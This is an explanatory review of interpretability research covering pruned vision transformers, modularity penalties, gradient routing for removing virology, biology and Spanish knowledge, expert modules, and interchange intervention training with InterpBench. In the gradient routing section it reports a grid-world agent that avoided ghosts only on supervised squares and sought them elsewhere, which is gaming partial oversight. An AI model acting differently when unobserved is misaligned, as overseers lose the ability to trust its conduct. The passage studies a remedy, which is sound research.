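Deleting a trained network's smallest weights is a common way to compress it and takes little compute. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, tested whether this sparsity is enough to make the computation simple, using vision transformers that sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights, trained the models further to recover accuracy, and extracted a circuit for each of 100 classes.

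Zhang extracted circuits using a learned mask with mean ablation, as Gao and colleagues had done, but made three changes to address problems like those Drori found. The masked model had to reproduce the full model's decisions, including its mistakes, instead of the correct labels. Normalization could not divide by less than it did in the full model, so it could not amplify the remaining nodes as described above. Zhang compared circuits from different models only after trimming them to agree equally well with their full models.

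These are results for one pruning method, followed by further training on labelled images:

| | Original model | 70% of weights removed | 90% of weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modularity of the weights | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Average circuit, as a share of all nodes | 15.0% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Average circuit, as a share of the surviving weights | 22.8% | 24.2% | 24.9% |

Modularity here measures how much more cleanly the weights divide into separate groups than shuffled copies do. By that measure, pruning greatly simplified the wiring. The circuits contained about 3 and 9 times fewer weights than the original model's, but only because pruning had removed weights everywhere. The number of nodes a person would have to understand rose slightly. Circuits for different classes also shared at least as many of their nodes as before.

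Without the limit on normalization, pruned models would have seemed to have smaller circuits, because the original model's circuits then agreed much less with the full model, while those of the most heavily pruned models lost little agreement. When Zhang replaced removed nodes with their values on other images instead of their means, one model with 90% of its weights removed no longer had detectably larger circuits than the original. No setting that Zhang tried made the circuits of pruned models clearly smaller.

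Zhang also tested whether the circuits contain what the network needs to recognize each class. Removing 70% of the weights without further training lowered accuracy on the American alligator from 92% to 48%. Restoring removed weights inside the alligator circuit, which Zhang had found before pruning, brought accuracy back to 92%. Across all 100 classes, restoring weights in a class's own circuit undid 93% of the drop in the log-probability of the right class, or 81% with a different pruning method. Restoring the same number of weights in other classes' circuits or among random nodes undid at most 42%. So it is unlikely that the circuits failed to shrink only because the extraction had picked irrelevant nodes.

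Some of the 16-fold difference in language models could arise in the same way, because it is a difference in the number of edges. Two circuits with the same number of nodes will have very different numbers of edges if one comes from a model with few weights. However, Drori counted nodes, and the sparse language models still had smaller circuits on most tasks.

The two kinds of model may differ because of when they became sparse. Zhang suggests that training under a sparsity rule can shape a network's computation to fit the rule, whereas pruning deletes weights from a computation that has already formed. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), which describes models trained further to make their attention sparse, offers some support. In GPT-2, only about 5–10% of the sparse model's attention links matched the strongest links in the corresponding head of the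 dense model, compared with 2–5% for randomly paired heads. The further training had apparently moved much of the computation to new paths. Training the same vision transformers with sparse weights from the start would test the idea directly, but Zhang did not do this. Zhang's models also kept at least 10% of their weights, far more than the sparsest language models did.

### Two separate questions

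Whether sparse weights simplified a model's computation is a separate question from whether an extracted circuit shows that computation. Pruning could find a misleading circuit in a model that computes something simple, or a tidy circuit in a model whose real computation is spread over many other nodes.

In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse model the size of GPT-2 and extracted circuits for four language tasks. On two of the tasks, ablating the circuits hardly reduced the model's preference for the right answer, or even increased it. The model may have had other routes to the answer, or the method may have chosen the wrong nodes, and these explanations can be hard to tell apart. The result does not contradict the necessity test by Gao and colleagues, because the model was only 68% sparse, had no limit on its activations,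 and had its circuit nodes selected by a simpler method than a learned mask. But it shows that sparse training alone doesn't guarantee a circuit that the model needs.

Yan and colleagues had more success with an existing dense model. They replaced each of its weight matrices with a product of two sparse ones and then retrained the nonzero values. The resulting circuits were necessary on all four tasks, and the method used less than 1% as much text as training the sparse model. The modified model reached a similar next-token loss, but it only approximates the original, so its circuits may differ from the original's computation.

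Circuits from two models can also appear similar because of how the comparison breaks ties between attention heads. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs. They listed the ten most important heads in each circuit and measured overlap as the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either. Many heads had tied scores. When the software broke ties by taking heads in numerical order, the overlap between the dense model and one with 75% of its weights at zero was 0.67, but it fell to 0.03 when ties were broken at random.

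Ablation provided a more direct test of the same sparse model. Some proofs combine two simpler rules, and the circuits for these proofs contained nodes that were absent from the circuits for the simpler rules. When Sheng and Fu ablated these extra nodes, accuracy on the five combined tasks fell from 97.5–100% to between 29.5% and 94%, while accuracy on the simpler tasks stayed at 99.5% or higher. The extra nodes therefore had a specific function in the full model, although the size of the effect varied greatly between tasks.

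The answer to the first question is probably yes, at least in part, for small language models trained with sparse weights. The single-weight results support this without relying on pruning, and the failures on long lists occurred in an unpruned model. By contrast, deleting weights from an already trained vision transformer did not simplify its decisions. The second question needs a separate answer for each circuit, because the same pruning method can find both a mechanism that predicts a model's mistakes and a 30-node solution to a task the model never learned.

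## Dividing a network into modules

A network has structural modularity if its units form groups with many strong connections inside each group and few between groups. It has functional specialization if one group does a job that the others do not do. Designers usually impose structural modularity because they want functional specialization, which would let a person study, monitor or remove one group at a time. However, the two properties are distinct. When Zhang pruned vision transformers, their weights separated into cleaner groups, but the circuit for each class still contained about as many nodes as before.

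### Two subnetworks and two digits

A common measure of structural modularity, Q, is the share of connections that lie inside groups, minus the share that would lie there if the same connections were rewired at random. Take four neurons in two groups of two. Each neuron connects to itself and to the other neuron in its group, which makes eight connections. Add one connection in each direction between the groups, and 8 of the 10 connections are internal. Random rewiring would leave half of them inside, so Q = 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. For two equal groups with every possible internal connection,

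Q = ½ · (1 − p) / (1 + p)

where p is the share of possible connections between the groups that exist. In the example, p is 1/4. Without any connections between the groups, Q reaches its maximum of 0.5.

Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, tested how high Q has to be before the groups specialize. They linked two subnetworks of 100 neurons and gave each its own handwritten digit. The network had to output the first digit if both were odd or both even, and the second digit otherwise. For 3 and 7 the answer is 3, and for 3 and 8 it is 8. Each subnetwork can therefore specialize in its own digit and pass on only whether it is odd or even. Béna and Goodman varied the number of connections in each direction from 1 to all 10,000, and training determined where they went.

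They measured specialization in three ways:

- **Readout.** They passed each subnetwork's output through a layer of five neurons, froze the trained network, and retrained only the last weights to name one of the digits. The layer had to be narrow because a readout from all 100 neurons could name the digits even when the subnetwork was random and untrained.
- **Mask.** They searched for the 5% of weights that best recognized one digit and counted how many of them lay in each subnetwork.
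- **Correlation.** They compared a subnetwork's activity on pairs of inputs that had one digit in common. In a specialized subnetwork, activity should stay much the same when only the other subnetwork's digit changes.

Each method gives one value for the subnetwork's own digit and one for the other digit. The specialization score is (own − other)/(own + other), so a readout with 90% accuracy on the subnetwork's own digit and 30% on the other scores 0.5.

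At Q = 0.35, which is 70% of the maximum, the subnetworks showed little or no specialization. By the formula, this Q corresponds to about 1,760 connections in each direction. The readout and correlation scores began to rise only above Q = 0.49, or below about 100 connections. The mask score rose earlier, but only slightly until Q passed 0.4, at about 1,100 connections. The task requires the subnetworks to exchange a single yes-or-no fact, and even 100 connections can carry far more than that.

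The readout is a probe, and none of these measures is an ablation, so a high score for the other subnetwork's digit is weak evidence that a subnetwork uses that digit. A low score is more informative, since a subnetwork can hardly use information it doesn't contain. The three methods have different weaknesses, but all indicate that specialization requires very few connections.

The journal version, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025), keeps the main finding and adds conditions. Specialization emerged only when the features of the input were meaningfully separable, and mostly when the network had very limited resources. The results were similar in several variants of the architecture. Specialization also changed over time as information flowed between the subnetworks, so a single measurement can be misleading.

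### Penalizing links between clusters

Q counts connections, but most networks are dense, so a training loss has to consider the sizes of the weights. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) found that trained networks were often more clusterable than random ones, and that a training penalty could increase this further with little loss of accuracy. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, used a simpler measure:

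C = (sum of squared weights inside clusters) / (sum of all squared weights)

Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and each cluster contains one of each. If the two weights inside clusters are 2 and the two between clusters are 1, C is 8/10, or 0.8. Halving the weights between clusters raises it to 8/8.5, or 0.94. The training loss is

L = L_task − λ·C

so with λ = 40, the value Golechha and colleagues used, that change lowers the loss by about 5.6.

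Like attention weights, C ignores the size of the activations that the weights multiply, so a high C doesn't guarantee that little information passes between the clusters.

Ordinary training did not produce clean clusters. When Golechha and colleagues used an algorithm to divide a layer of an image classifier into two clusters, C was only 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a random division. For modular training, they fixed equal clusters in advance because starting from the algorithm's clusters made no lasting difference.

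They then tested a four-cluster classifier for ten kinds of object. They checked whether each cluster was sufficient by setting the activations of all the others to zero, and whether it was necessary by setting only its own activations to zero. One cluster was both sufficient and necessary for recognizing deer, and another was for trucks. On average across the ten classes, circuits in a model without the penalty contained 61% more parameters than those in the clustered model.

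This is good evidence of specialization in a small classifier, but the evidence from language is weaker. Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 with clustered MLP weights, then turned off all but one of the four clusters at a time on texts that the intact model predicted correctly. In a model trained without the clustering penalty, about 30% of the predictions failed whichever cluster was left on, compared with about 1% in the modular model. They interpret this to mean that most predictions need only one or two clusters. But their appendix defines this number as how many clusters fail when left on alone. By that definition, for most predictions, at least two of the four clusters were each enough without the others, which suggests redundancy instead of specialization. The attention heads and the residual stream were also still working and may have supplied most of the answer.

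A clustered network can also learn the same algorithm as an ordinary one. Golechha and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition, and it solved the task with almost no weight between clusters. Its embeddings had nearly the same pattern of frequencies as an ordinary model's, which suggests that both used the same algorithm. Separate clusters should still make that algorithm easier to trace.

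### Choosing which weights can learn

A designer can also control where a network learns something. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) does this by masking gradients. For each training example, ordinary training works backwards through the network to calculate how every weight should change. Gradient routing multiplies chosen parts of this calculation by a mask that depends on the example, where 1 lets the update through and 0 blocks it. The network still computes its answer with all its parts, and training uses the same task loss.

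In the earlier two-channel model, with output a·s + b·r, the structure loss penalized only appearance and could not influence how training split the output between a and b. A mask that blocks updates to b does control the split, because only a can then change to reduce the error. Training from a = b = 0 therefore ends at a = 1 and b = 0.

Masks work less well when some examples lack labels. Suppose a random half of the examples are labelled and update only a, while the rest update both weights. Then a grows twice as fast as b, and training ends at a = 2/3 and b = 1/3. But if the labelled examples come first, a reaches 1 before the unlabelled ones arrive, and no error is left to change b. Cloud and colleagues propose that a similar effect, which they call absorption, occurs in larger networks. Once a region has learned from labelled examples, it also reduces the error on related unlabelled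 ones, so less error remains to train the rest of the network to do the same thing.

In one test, they trained a network to compress images of digits into 32 numbers and then reconstruct the images. They routed the digits 0–4 to one half of the 32 numbers and 5–9 to the other, and added a penalty on the size of the numbers. They then trained a separate decoder on the half assigned to 5–9. It could reconstruct those digits, but it produced almost the same image for every 0–4 input, so that half was missing most of the information about 0–4.

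In a language model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed the word "California" to a single entry of the residual stream in the middle layers. The output directions for "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also came to align with that entry, though they had routed only "California". Adding one number to the entry steered the model toward writing about California.

### What was left after removing a region

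If a region contains all of a capability, deleting it should remove that capability and leave other capabilities intact. Cloud and colleagues tested this with a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They added neurons, routed words from stories about forests and trees to those neurons, deleted them after training, and briefly retrained the model on other stories to repair the damage.

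When only some of the forest stories had labels, this removed more than leaving the labelled stories out of training did. When all of them had labels, leaving them out was the most robust method. The routed model also became worse at other stories, in proportion to how much data the researchers had routed. An alternative with a separate module for labelled forest stories failed unless every forest story had a label, because the main module learned about forests from the unlabelled ones.

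Cloud and colleagues also trained a model with 700 million parameters and routed 20 virology words, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. These are the increases in loss after they deleted those neurons, and after they retrained the model on ordinary text and then on two virology examples:

| Text | After deletion | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | 1.687 | 0.182 |
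| Virology, without the 20 routed words | 1.638 | 0.171 |
| Ordinary web text | 1.939 | 0.032 |

Deleting the neurons damaged performance on ordinary text even more than on virology, so the region was clearly not used only for virology. The damage to virology was greater only after retraining, when the model had recovered better on ordinary text. Results were similar without the routed words, so the effect extended beyond those words. But the model regained most of its lost performance on virology after two examples, so either much of the relevant knowledge had remained elsewhere in the network or the model could quickly relearn it.

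Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) changed the method in two ways in *Beyond Data Filtering*. Cloud and colleagues had masked gradients at activations in selected layers, which still let some weights outside the region learn from the routed examples. The new version masks the gradients of the weights themselves, in every layer. It also sets the region to zero on some of the examples labelled as unrelated to the topic, so the rest of the network has to learn to work without the region. This should prevent much of the damage seen in the earlier model.

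Shilov and colleagues first trained a model of 64 million parameters on stories in English and Spanish and assigned Spanish to one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP neurons in each block. They then deleted this region and estimated how much Spanish text an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. In a run where 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label, an ordinary model would have needed 965,000 tokens. By this measure, less than 1% of what the model could have learned from the unlabelled text had leaked into the rest of the network. Leakage was lower in larger models, though the largest had only 64 million parameters.

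They also looked for absorption directly by giving the trained model Spanish text without any masks. The largest relative updates were in the Spanish region. But the rest of the network received updates of similar size from Spanish and English, so the size of the updates alone can't explain why so little Spanish leaked.

The harder test was to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. An automatic classifier labeled whole articles, so articles labeled as other subjects could still contain some biology. At any given loss on general topics, the model had a higher loss on biology than models trained without the biology articles, and than models trained without the articles on biology, medicine, chemistry and the environment. The model needed about 5–6% more computation than ordinary training to reach the same general performance.

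Shilov and colleagues then retrained the models on biology to see how quickly they recovered. The model with the deleted region needed 92 million tokens to match an ordinary model, as did the model trained on the most strictly filtered data. A model altered after training by a standard unlearning method needed only 13 million. This suggests that deleting the region removed knowledge that the standard method only suppressed. Part of the slower recovery may reflect the slightly worse general performance of the model with the deletion. The tests also measure prediction loss, not whether someone could still get useful biological information from the model, and a user could supply missing facts in the prompt.

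Gradient masks have a practical advantage over a penalty on appearance, because the network can't show the right pattern while learning the capability in weights that the mask protects. But a mask applies only to the labelled examples, so the capability can still develop outside its intended region from other data. Removing that region tests how far this has happened.

Cloud and colleagues also applied gradient routing to behaviour, in a small grid world where an agent should go to diamonds and avoid ghosts. The reward could distinguish the two in only some episodes, and the agent could see which squares were under supervision. When trained with ordinary rewards, the agent avoided ghosts on supervised squares and went to nearby ghosts elsewhere. With gradient routing, supervised episodes that ended at a diamond updated one module, and those that ended at a ghost updated another. Using only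 the diamond module made the agent seek diamonds even on unsupervised squares. With 5% supervision, gradient routing did about as well as the other methods did with six times as much.

### Modules assigned by function

Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model contains several alternative blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to one or a few of them. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) gave the experts functions modelled on networks in the human brain: language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world.

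They made four copies, or experts, of every transformer block in an existing language model and trained them in three stages. In the first stage, another language model labelled each sentence of 3,055 worked answers with one of the four functions, and only the matching expert processed and learned from that sentence. The second stage trained only the router on the same answers. The third stage trained the whole model on 939,000 ordinary examples, with the router free to choose among the experts. All three stages used only the next-token loss, so the assignment of data in the first stage determined each expert's function. Later training largely preserved this division.

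In models with one and three billion parameters, removing the logic expert greatly lowered scores on two mathematics benchmarks, while removing the social expert slightly raised them. The two experts are the same size, so losing a quarter of each layer alone doesn't explain the drop. Removing the language expert hurt every benchmark, and some mixed reasoning tasks relied on several experts. The experts' functions therefore overlap, but the logic expert contributes something to mathematics that the social expert doesn't.

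AlKhamissi and colleagues compared these models with mixtures of the same kind, trained on the same data but without assigned functions. The smaller model did significantly better than its counterpart, while the larger one did so on only some benchmarks. Assigning functions therefore reduced performance little or not at all here. In both models, a neuroscience test for finding brain regions involved in reasoning about other minds did not isolate the social expert well, so the evidence that this expert does what its name suggests is weaker than for the logic expert.

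A router's choices alone are poor evidence of such specialization. In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) studied Command A+, a model with 218 billion parameters and 128 routed experts per layer, whose developers had not assigned experts to particular subjects or languages. For each of six subjects or languages, they selected the 16 experts that the router favoured most for that type of text, then prevented the router from choosing them. They counted a group as a module if removing it harmed the model's performance more than removing random experts did, and harmed performance on the group's own type of text at least three times as much as on any other.

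Only the Arabic group passed reliably. Removing it raised the loss on Arabic by 1.80 nats and on English, the next most affected language, by 0.43. Removing the Spanish group raised the loss on Spanish by 1.29 nats and on Arabic by 0.43, which put it right at the threshold, and its result changed with the choice of texts. Removing the mathematics experts also lowered scores on general reasoning. A router can therefore favour certain experts for a subject without making them a separate module for it, though results from one model don't establish how common this is.

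### Modules that individual neurons do not show

All these methods assign functions to particular neurons, heads or blocks. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) argue that a network can have separate functions even if every neuron takes part in all of them. The functions may occupy separate subspaces (sets of directions in activation space).

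Two functions in a network can be separate even when no single-neuron ablation shows it. Suppose one function uses a number p and the other uses q, but the two neurons contain p + q and p − q. The next layer can recover p as half their sum and q as half their difference. If p = 3 and q = 1, the neurons are at 4 and 2. Setting the first neuron to zero changes both recovered values, giving p = 1 and q = −1. Removing the direction (1, 1) instead subtracts 3 from each neuron, leaving 1 and −1, so p becomes zero and q stays at 1.

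Saha and colleagues looked for such directions at three levels of freedom. They first assigned whole neurons to each function, then allowed any rotation of the activations, and finally allowed other invertible linear changes, within limits. They called a division modular if removing either part impaired one function and spared the other. They scored how cleanly this happened in recurrent networks trained on 11 simple cognitive tasks, using a pair of tasks that share no computation:

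| Activation function | Neurons grouped by task activity | Best grouping of neurons found | Rotation | Other linear changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 0.59 | – | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

In the tanh networks, removing subspaces separated the tasks well, but no grouping of neurons did. The evidence is weaker for pretrained vision and language models. Saha and colleagues found subspaces for the content and style of images, and for the meaning and grammar of sentences. They tested these by checking whether inputs with similar activations in a subspace shared the expected property. This is evidence that the information can be decoded from the subspace, but not that the model uses it in its computation.

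Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) did find a division among neurons in language models. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, they compared circuits for 46 tasks in language and in formal, social and physical reasoning. The neurons for different tasks overlapped when the tasks use the same network in the human brain, and were distinct otherwise. The two findings may be compatible, since broad domains could have their own neurons while functions within a domain, such as grammar and meaning, share them.

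If separate functions can share neurons, a loss defined on neurons may penalize a network that is already modular. In the example with p and q, suppose the next layer keeps p and reverses the sign of q. The neurons then change from (p + q, p − q) to (p − q, p + q), so the layer swaps their values. If each neuron is its own cluster, every nonzero weight runs between clusters and C is 0, even though p and q never affect each other. Matching each input neuron with the opposite output neuron would raise C to 1, but each cluster would still carry both p and q.

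Training with such a loss might only rotate functions that were already separate so that they line up with neurons, which could make the network easier to read without changing how it divides its computation. A loss could instead reward separation between learned subspaces, but choosing those subspaces only by what can be decoded from them would have the same problem as probes. Gradient routing depends less on how an ordinary network arranges its functions, because the designer chooses the location before training and the network adapts to that choice as it learns.

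## Training on interventions instead of appearances

Gradient routing lets a designer choose where a network learns something, but not the steps it follows. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced interchange intervention training, in which the designer writes those steps as a small program. The loss compares how the network and the program respond to a change in an intermediate value, so training includes the test of whether the network causally uses that value.

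### One swap

Take the task of adding three digits, a, b and c. One program for it has a single intermediate step:

S = a + b

output = S + c

The designer assigns S, here the sum of the first two input numbers, to a set of activations h, such as half the units of a middle layer. Each training step uses two inputs, a base and a source. Suppose the base is 2, 3, 4 and the source is 5, 1, 7. S is 5 for the base and 6 for the source, so if the program runs on the base but takes S from the source, it outputs 6 + 4 = 10. An interchange intervention makes the same swap in the network, which runs on the base with h set to its values from the source. Training pushes the resulting output toward 10.

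Other outputs would show what is wrong. If the network still answers 9, the swap had no effect, so the sum is bypassing h. If it answers 13, h probably contains the source's full sum, and the later layers ignore the base's third digit.

The loss is

L_swap = average over pairs of ℓ(network's output on the base with h from the source, program's output on the base with S from the source)

where ℓ is an ordinary loss such as cross-entropy. The swap is part of the network's forward run, so ordinary gradients are enough, unlike in the loss that Balesni and colleagues proposed for their two-hop questions. The gradients change both the layers that use h and the layers that computed it from the source.

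The intervention loss depends on a and b in the earlier two-channel model, with output a·s + b·r, whereas the structure loss did not. If s comes from a source x′ and r comes from the base x, the output is a·x′ + b·x and the target is x′. Averaged over independent x and x′, the squared error is (1 − a)² + b². This is 2 for the model that bypasses s, 0.5 for the one that uses both channels equally, and zero only when a = 1 and b = 0.

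Geiger and colleagues proved that if the loss is zero for every pair of inputs, swapping the assigned activations in the network always has the same effect as swapping the corresponding variables in the program. In practice, they report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the program give the same output.

A network can answer every possible input correctly and still fail some swaps. In one example, a network computes "p and q" by adding two hidden numbers and answering "true" if the sum exceeds 1. The first number should stand for p and the second for q. When only p is true, the first number is 0.45, and when only q is true, the second is 0.5. A swap that combines these two values should give "true", but they add up to 0.95, so the network answers "false". The network got all four inputs right but only 81.25% of the swaps. One training step on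 a swap raised this to 100%.

### Swaps compared with readouts

Geiger and colleagues also trained networks with a loss on linear readouts of the program's variables, the kind of loss Bai and colleagues used for running sums. This allows a direct comparison between rewarding a network for making the variables decodable and rewarding it for using them in its computation.

In one task, an image contains four handwritten digits in a grid, and the top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. The training images never showed certain digits in certain positions, such as a 2 at the top right, but the test images did. The program reads each digit and then picks one. These are the results for ResNet18 on the test images:

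| Training | Right answers | Interchange intervention accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00% | 20.60% |
| Readouts | 0.00% | 20.50% |
| Extra images with digits moved between positions | 90.90% | 92.00% |
| Swaps | 93.93% | 94.85% |
| Swaps and readouts | 96.01% | 96.64% |
| Swaps within the same position only | 0.09% | 16.88% |

Readouts alone gave no benefit here, but they helped a little when combined with swaps. The main method also copied activations between positions, for instance from a 2 at the top left to the top right, which gave the network practice with the missing cases. Without these swaps between positions (last row), it failed almost completely on the test, although its interchange intervention accuracy on the training images was 99.47%. Matching the program on the training swaps therefore did not make the network follow it on new kinds of input. Moving digits between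 images, without changing any activations, gave most of the same benefit.

The two methods differed more on a language task. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT to judge whether one sentence entails or contradicts another, and assigned the relation between two matching phrases to a vector in the network. BERT trained on extra examples built from the program gave nearly perfect answers but had very low interchange intervention accuracy. BERT trained with swaps scored close to 100% on both measures when the relation was assigned to a middle or later layer. The model trained on extra examples may have computed the relation somewhere else, but editing the assigned vector would not have produced the program's result.

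### Nodes that the program leaves out

The swaps replace only activations that the designer has assigned to the program. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *INTERPBENCH* that the rest of the network can still affect the output. Their example is a program that computes 3x + 2 and a network with three nodes, only one of which is assigned to the program.

There are at least two ways for this to happen. In each of the networks below, the output is the sum of the three nodes, the base is x = 1, and the source is x = 4:

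| | Nodes that cancel | Work finished elsewhere | Constant help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node 1 (assigned) | 3x + 2 | x | 3x |
| Node 2 | x | 2 · (node 1) + 2 | 2 |
| Node 3 | −x | 0 | 0 |
| Output on the base | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Output with node 1 from the source (program: 14) | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Output with node 2 from the source | 8 | 11 | 5 |
| Output with node 2 set to zero | 4 | 1 | 3 |

All three networks answer correctly and pass every swap of node 1. In the first, nodes 2 and 3 carry information about x that cancels out as long as nobody disturbs either node. In the second, node 1 contains only x, and most of the arithmetic happens in a node that the program doesn't mention.

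Gupta and colleagues therefore added a strictness loss, which swaps an unassigned node u and penalizes any departure from the right answer:

L_strict = average over pairs of ℓ(network's output on the base with u from the source, right answer for the base)

The full loss is

L = L_task + w₁·L_swap + w₂·L_strict

Their main models used a w₁ of 1 and a w₂ between 0.4 and 10, depending on the task. The new term has a similar purpose to Debot and Marra's side-channel penalty, but it inserts values from other inputs instead of a constant.

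The strictness loss rules out the first two networks in the table but not the third. In that network, node 2 adds a constant 2 on every input, which only zero ablation reveals.

### How closely the trained models match

InterpBench is a collection of 86 small transformers trained in this strict way. It is used to test methods for finding circuits, which requires models whose circuits are already known. Most of the programs the transformers were trained to match are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to things a transformer can do. A compiler called Tracr can turn a RASP program into transformer weights, but most of those weights are zero, so the result doesn't resemble a trained network. Gupta and colleagues therefore used the compiled networks as the programs and trained ordinary-looking transformers to match them, assigning whole attention heads and MLP blocks to parts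 of the compiled network.

They trained their 16 main models with the strictness loss until every swap in the validation data had the right effect, for both assigned and unassigned nodes. They also trained a second set without that loss. In the second set, swapping the assigned nodes still always had the right effect, but swapping many of the unassigned nodes changed the output, which hardly ever happened in the main models.

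The match looks less complete under other kinds of ablation. For six of the strict models, the middle columns below show the largest share of outputs that changed when the researchers altered a single unassigned node. The last column shows accuracy when they set all unassigned nodes to their means at once.

| Program | Swapped | Set to mean | Set to zero | Accuracy, all at mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
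| Fraction of tokens so far that are "x" | 9% | 9% | 43% | 0% |
| Share of opening minus share of closing tokens | 0% | 0% | 100% | 52.5% |
| Copy the input | 1% | 1% | 0% | 63.2% |
| List the unique tokens | 4% | 4% | 11% | 88.9% |
| Detect spam keywords | 0% | 0% | 10% | 100% |
| Judge sentiment from emojis | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

In half of the 16 models, setting some unassigned node to zero changed at least a few outputs. Constant contributions like the one in the 3x + 2 example would explain this. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

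The results in the last column are harder to dismiss. The first two programs output a number, and the test is strict because it counts an answer as wrong if it is off by 0.05 or more. With a tolerance of 0.25, the first model's accuracy rises to 84.1%. But the copying model also lost more than a third of its accuracy, which the tolerance cannot explain. Gupta and colleagues favour the explanation that setting many nodes to their means can put a network in a state it has never been in. Another possibility is that the unassigned nodes act as backups for one another, which training could not have prevented because it swapped them one at a time. For 69 models added later, the researchers swapped a random half of the unassigned nodes together to discourage backups.

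In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. They used the method of Gupta and colleagues to make 100 networks for each program, all at least 96% accurate. They then scored how similar the networks' activations were, where 1 means two groups can't be distinguished by similarity and 0 means they always can. Networks for the same program scored high, while the average was 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. All 600 networks do the same task, so the choice of program evidently shaped their internals. Similar activations don't prove that a network follows its program, but this comparison doesn't depend on the swaps used in training.

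Because InterpBench's circuits are known, it can also expose weaknesses in the methods that search for circuits. Gupta and colleagues tested learning a mask over nodes, the general approach whose failures Drori documented in sparse models. It recovered the circuits significantly less well than ACDC, which tests connections one by one with interventions. The gap may be smaller in ordinary models, because learned masks depend on gradients, which were unusually small in the strict models.

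### The price of knowing the answer

The designer has to know the algorithm before training starts. That is easy for copying or counting, but nobody can write down a complete program for predicting the next word of a text. The designer also has to choose which activations will represent each variable. In the digit-grid task, Geiger and colleagues had to assign each digit to activations directly above its part of the image, and layers close to the output did not work. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which uses the method for patients with type 1 diabetes, warns that different assignments can give different results.

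The known circuits in InterpBench models are small. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) used 84 of the models to test whether AI agents can explain circuits, and counted an average of 1.94 heads or MLP blocks per circuit, with ten in the largest. Many of the models also share the same circuit, although their programs differ. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) dropped 48 of the 84 because their circuits were identical to those of eight others.

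Tan and colleagues also tried to add new models using the same strict training. They started with 30 programs and tested each trained transformer on held-out inputs. Twenty-one transformers failed to reproduce their program's behaviour, and one program took too long to compile, which left eight. This failure rate is high for a method meant to guarantee a match, but it may overstate the difficulty. InterpBench already contained 59 programs from the same source, so the remaining candidates could have been harder, and more training or tuning might have fixed some of the failures.

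Training is slow for models of this size. Most InterpBench models took one to eight hours on a single GPU. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes a six-layer model trained in the strict way to name the right person at the end of a sentence, such as "Mary" when she and John visit a shop and he hands over a drink. The model's residual stream has only 64 dimensions, and training took 70 hours on an H100.

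### Moving the search from the network to the map

Existing software supports interchange intervention training on real language models. *pyvene* (2024), a code library for interventions, includes a short example that applies it to layer 8 of GPT-2. But recent work on larger models mostly uses the same loss to find a variable in an existing model. The loss then trains a map that converts activations into new coordinates, and the swap replaces some of those coordinates before converting back.

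The best-known method of this kind, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns a rotation of the activation space, much as Saha and colleagues did to separate functions that share neurons. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) trains toward the model's own output distribution instead of the correct answers. It locates variables in Gemma 2 2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, and performs about as well as DAS when both get the same data and training budget. Its interchange intervention accuracy was 89.34% without first filtering for questions that the model gets right, and 90.24% with the filter. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) learns a map that can bend the activation space as well as rotate it.

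A successful swap is weaker evidence that the network implements the algorithm the more flexible the map is. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map, practically any network matches any algorithm. The main conditions are that different inputs give different activations and that the later layers can produce every output. If the activations still contain all the information about the input, a powerful map can compute the algorithm's variable itself, carry out the swap, and then produce activations that make the network output the required answer. The swap can therefore succeed even when only the map implements the algorithm.

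Sutter and colleagues showed this with language models whose weights were still random. On the task with John and Mary, nonlinear maps reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, though the models could not do the task at all. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough, so the complexity of the map needed may be informative about the model. But Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

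This objection is weak against the original training method, which swaps fixed units or whole heads and changes the network to fit them, because there is no flexible map that could produce a high score by itself. The objection is much stronger when researchers train the map and leave the network unchanged. If that map is nonlinear, a high score is little evidence until it is compared with the score for a random network.

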